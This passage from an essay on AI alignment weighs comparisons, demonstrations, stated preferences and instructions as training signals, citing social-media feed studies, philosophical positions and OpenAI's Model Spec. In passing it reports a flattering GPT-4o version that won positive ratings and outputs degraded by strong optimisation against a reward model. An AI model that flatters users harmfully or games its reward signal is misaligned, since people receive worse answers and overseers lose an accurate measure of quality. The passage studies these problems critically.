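The "actual" recommendations did better on choice and enjoyment, and the "ideal" ones did better on endorsement. The researchers did not measure benefit itself, such as whether readers of the finance tips saved more money. People who think they ought to read about finance may feel better off afterwards even if they learned nothing.

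Both of the original questions asked people to judge articles that somebody else had written, so the experiment provides little evidence about demonstrations. But it shows that people can favour different content depending on how they are asked to judge it. Developers could easily test this with model outputs by asking some raters which answer they prefer and others which one they would ideally want an assistant to give.

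People's stated preferences can have their own biases. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected about 20 tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Half were the tweets the site's algorithm would have shown the user first, based on predicted engagement, and half were the latest from accounts the user followed. Users said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the latest ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier.

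The researchers then ranked the same tweets by users' answers and kept each person's top ten. These tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they included fewer from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Following stated preferences could therefore make people's feeds more pleasant while reinforcing their biases. However, there were only 20 tweets to choose from, so there may have been few civil ones from the other side to show.

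A later study of the same site, now called X, shows how easily a developer can misread a user's action. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the values expressed in posts and compared them with users' stated values. Posts that people liked or reposted tended to express values they held, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. These figures are uncertain because they come from 961 actions by 149 people, and few were replies.

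The researchers labelled the posts that people replied to, not the replies, so the results don't show that people express their values less faithfully when they write than when they click. Someone who writes a rebuttal may be stating their values exactly, but it would be a mistake to treat the rebuttal as a request for more posts of the same kind. According to code the company published in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

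### Four views about what to trust

People who accept all this evidence can still disagree about what a model should learn from.

People who trust judgments can argue that, because the model will do the writing, an annotator's own prose matters only as a clue to what they would like to receive. Comparisons let annotators express that preference directly. They also let people reward work they could not have produced, and the developer doesn't have to guess which other texts they were able to write. When raters approve confident mistakes, a supporter of this view would give them more time, expertise or help before going back to imitating less skilled writers. The limited success of the help that researchers have tried so far weakens this reply.

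An advantage of demonstrations is that no model has influenced them if the annotator works unaided. The outputs in a comparison often come from a system already trained to win approval, and over-optimisation makes them a worse guide to what people like. A writer also has to commit to every sentence, while a rater can approve a text without noticing most of it. This matters most when a text has to represent its author. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study often preferred AI paragraphs that gave readers a less accurate impression of them. The main objection is that tired or unskilled writers make many choices they would happily let somebody else change.

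A developer can treat both signals as fallible evidence rather than choose one for every task. Beshears and colleagues take a similar approach to public policy. They describe six ways to infer people's true interests, including self-reports, the choices of experienced people and the opinions of experts, and consider none ideal. They would have governments offer advice only when many of these measures agree, and let people decide when the measures conflict. Similarly, a developer could train a model firmly on qualities that people both produce and reward, and let each user set the qualities on which the signals disagree, such as length.

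Coyne adds that judgments can be evidence only if there is something for them to be evidence of. A medicine's correct dose is a matter of fact, so Coyne would treat annotators' judgments as evidence about it and give priority to annotators with relevant expertise. Whether a phrase is offensive depends on what a community thinks, which a representative sample can show. For an assistant's tone, Coyne sees no independent fact to discover and would leave the decision mostly to the developer. On politically controversial questions, Coyne would give representative annotators the authority to decide. Treating both signals as evidence therefore suits some qualities of an answer better than others. It also requires assumptions about how people make mistakes, which cannot be inferred from their behaviour alone.

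In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that an AI system should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a reward score leaves those reasons out. Using a single score also means assuming that people can always trade one value against another. Someone who wants an answer to be both kind and frank may have no fixed view about how much frankness to give up for a little more kindness.

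The researchers propose that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their social roles, which everyone with a stake would negotiate and agree on. A good career adviser, for example, tells clients about the weaknesses in their plans even if they would prefer flattery. On this view, the positive ratings for the flattering version of GPT-4o were not enough reason to release it, because a good assistant doesn't flatter people in ways that harm them.

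Somebody still has to find out what the norms are and how they apply to a particular answer. To do that, developers would probably have to ask people to state principles, judge cases or write examples, which would bring back the same signals and some of the same errors. But the question would change from "Which answer do you prefer?" to "Which answer would a good assistant give?" Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that current methods treat answers to these two kinds of question as the same.

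OpenAI's current policy combines parts of several of these views. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the company's guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Within boundaries that OpenAI sets, a model should serve what people value, and should ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of that. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the guidance also explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer.

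An instruction is more than evidence of what someone will choose, so Ellis and Huang's finding that past choices predicted later ones slightly better doesn't settle whether instructions should come first. Someone who has always chosen long answers can ask for a short one today, and a model that relied on past choices would overrule them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, written before the update, also defends following instructions as a way to respect people's autonomy. If the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be making moral judgments on a very broad scale.

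Models also differ in how much weight they give to instructions. Ellis and Huang gave agents both the instructions and the past choices. When the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent.

### Conditions that favour each signal

Which signal is closer to a person's intentions depends on the task, and one task can meet conditions that favour different signals. A wedding speech takes skill to write, which favours comparisons, but it also has to sound like the speaker, which favours demonstrations. A developer could ask the speaker to write a draft and then compare it with a model's version of it. The table shows which signal each condition favours when the others stay the same.

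| Condition | Signal it favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A good answer takes skill that annotators lack | Comparisons | Moderate. Expert writers' blind choices fit this account, but general readers agreed with each other little more often than chance. |
| Raters can easily check an answer | Comparisons. If checking is hard, demonstrations by experts may be safer. | Good evidence that raters approve errors they cannot easily check, but little that demonstrations do better on the same tasks. |
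| The person has to live with the result | Choices made after experiencing the results | Indirect. It comes from credit cards and savings, where high stakes without quick feedback did not prevent poor choices. |
| The text presents the person to others | Demonstrations, or drafts that the person has thoroughly revised | Mixed. Many writers preferred AI paragraphs that misrepresented them, but in a small test people preferred emails closer to their own writing. |
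| The developer optimises strongly against a reward model | New comparisons of the current model's outputs, with demonstrations as a check | Good evidence that strong optimisation can make outputs worse, but weak evidence that demonstrations prevent this. Optimising for overlap with human-written summaries also failed. |
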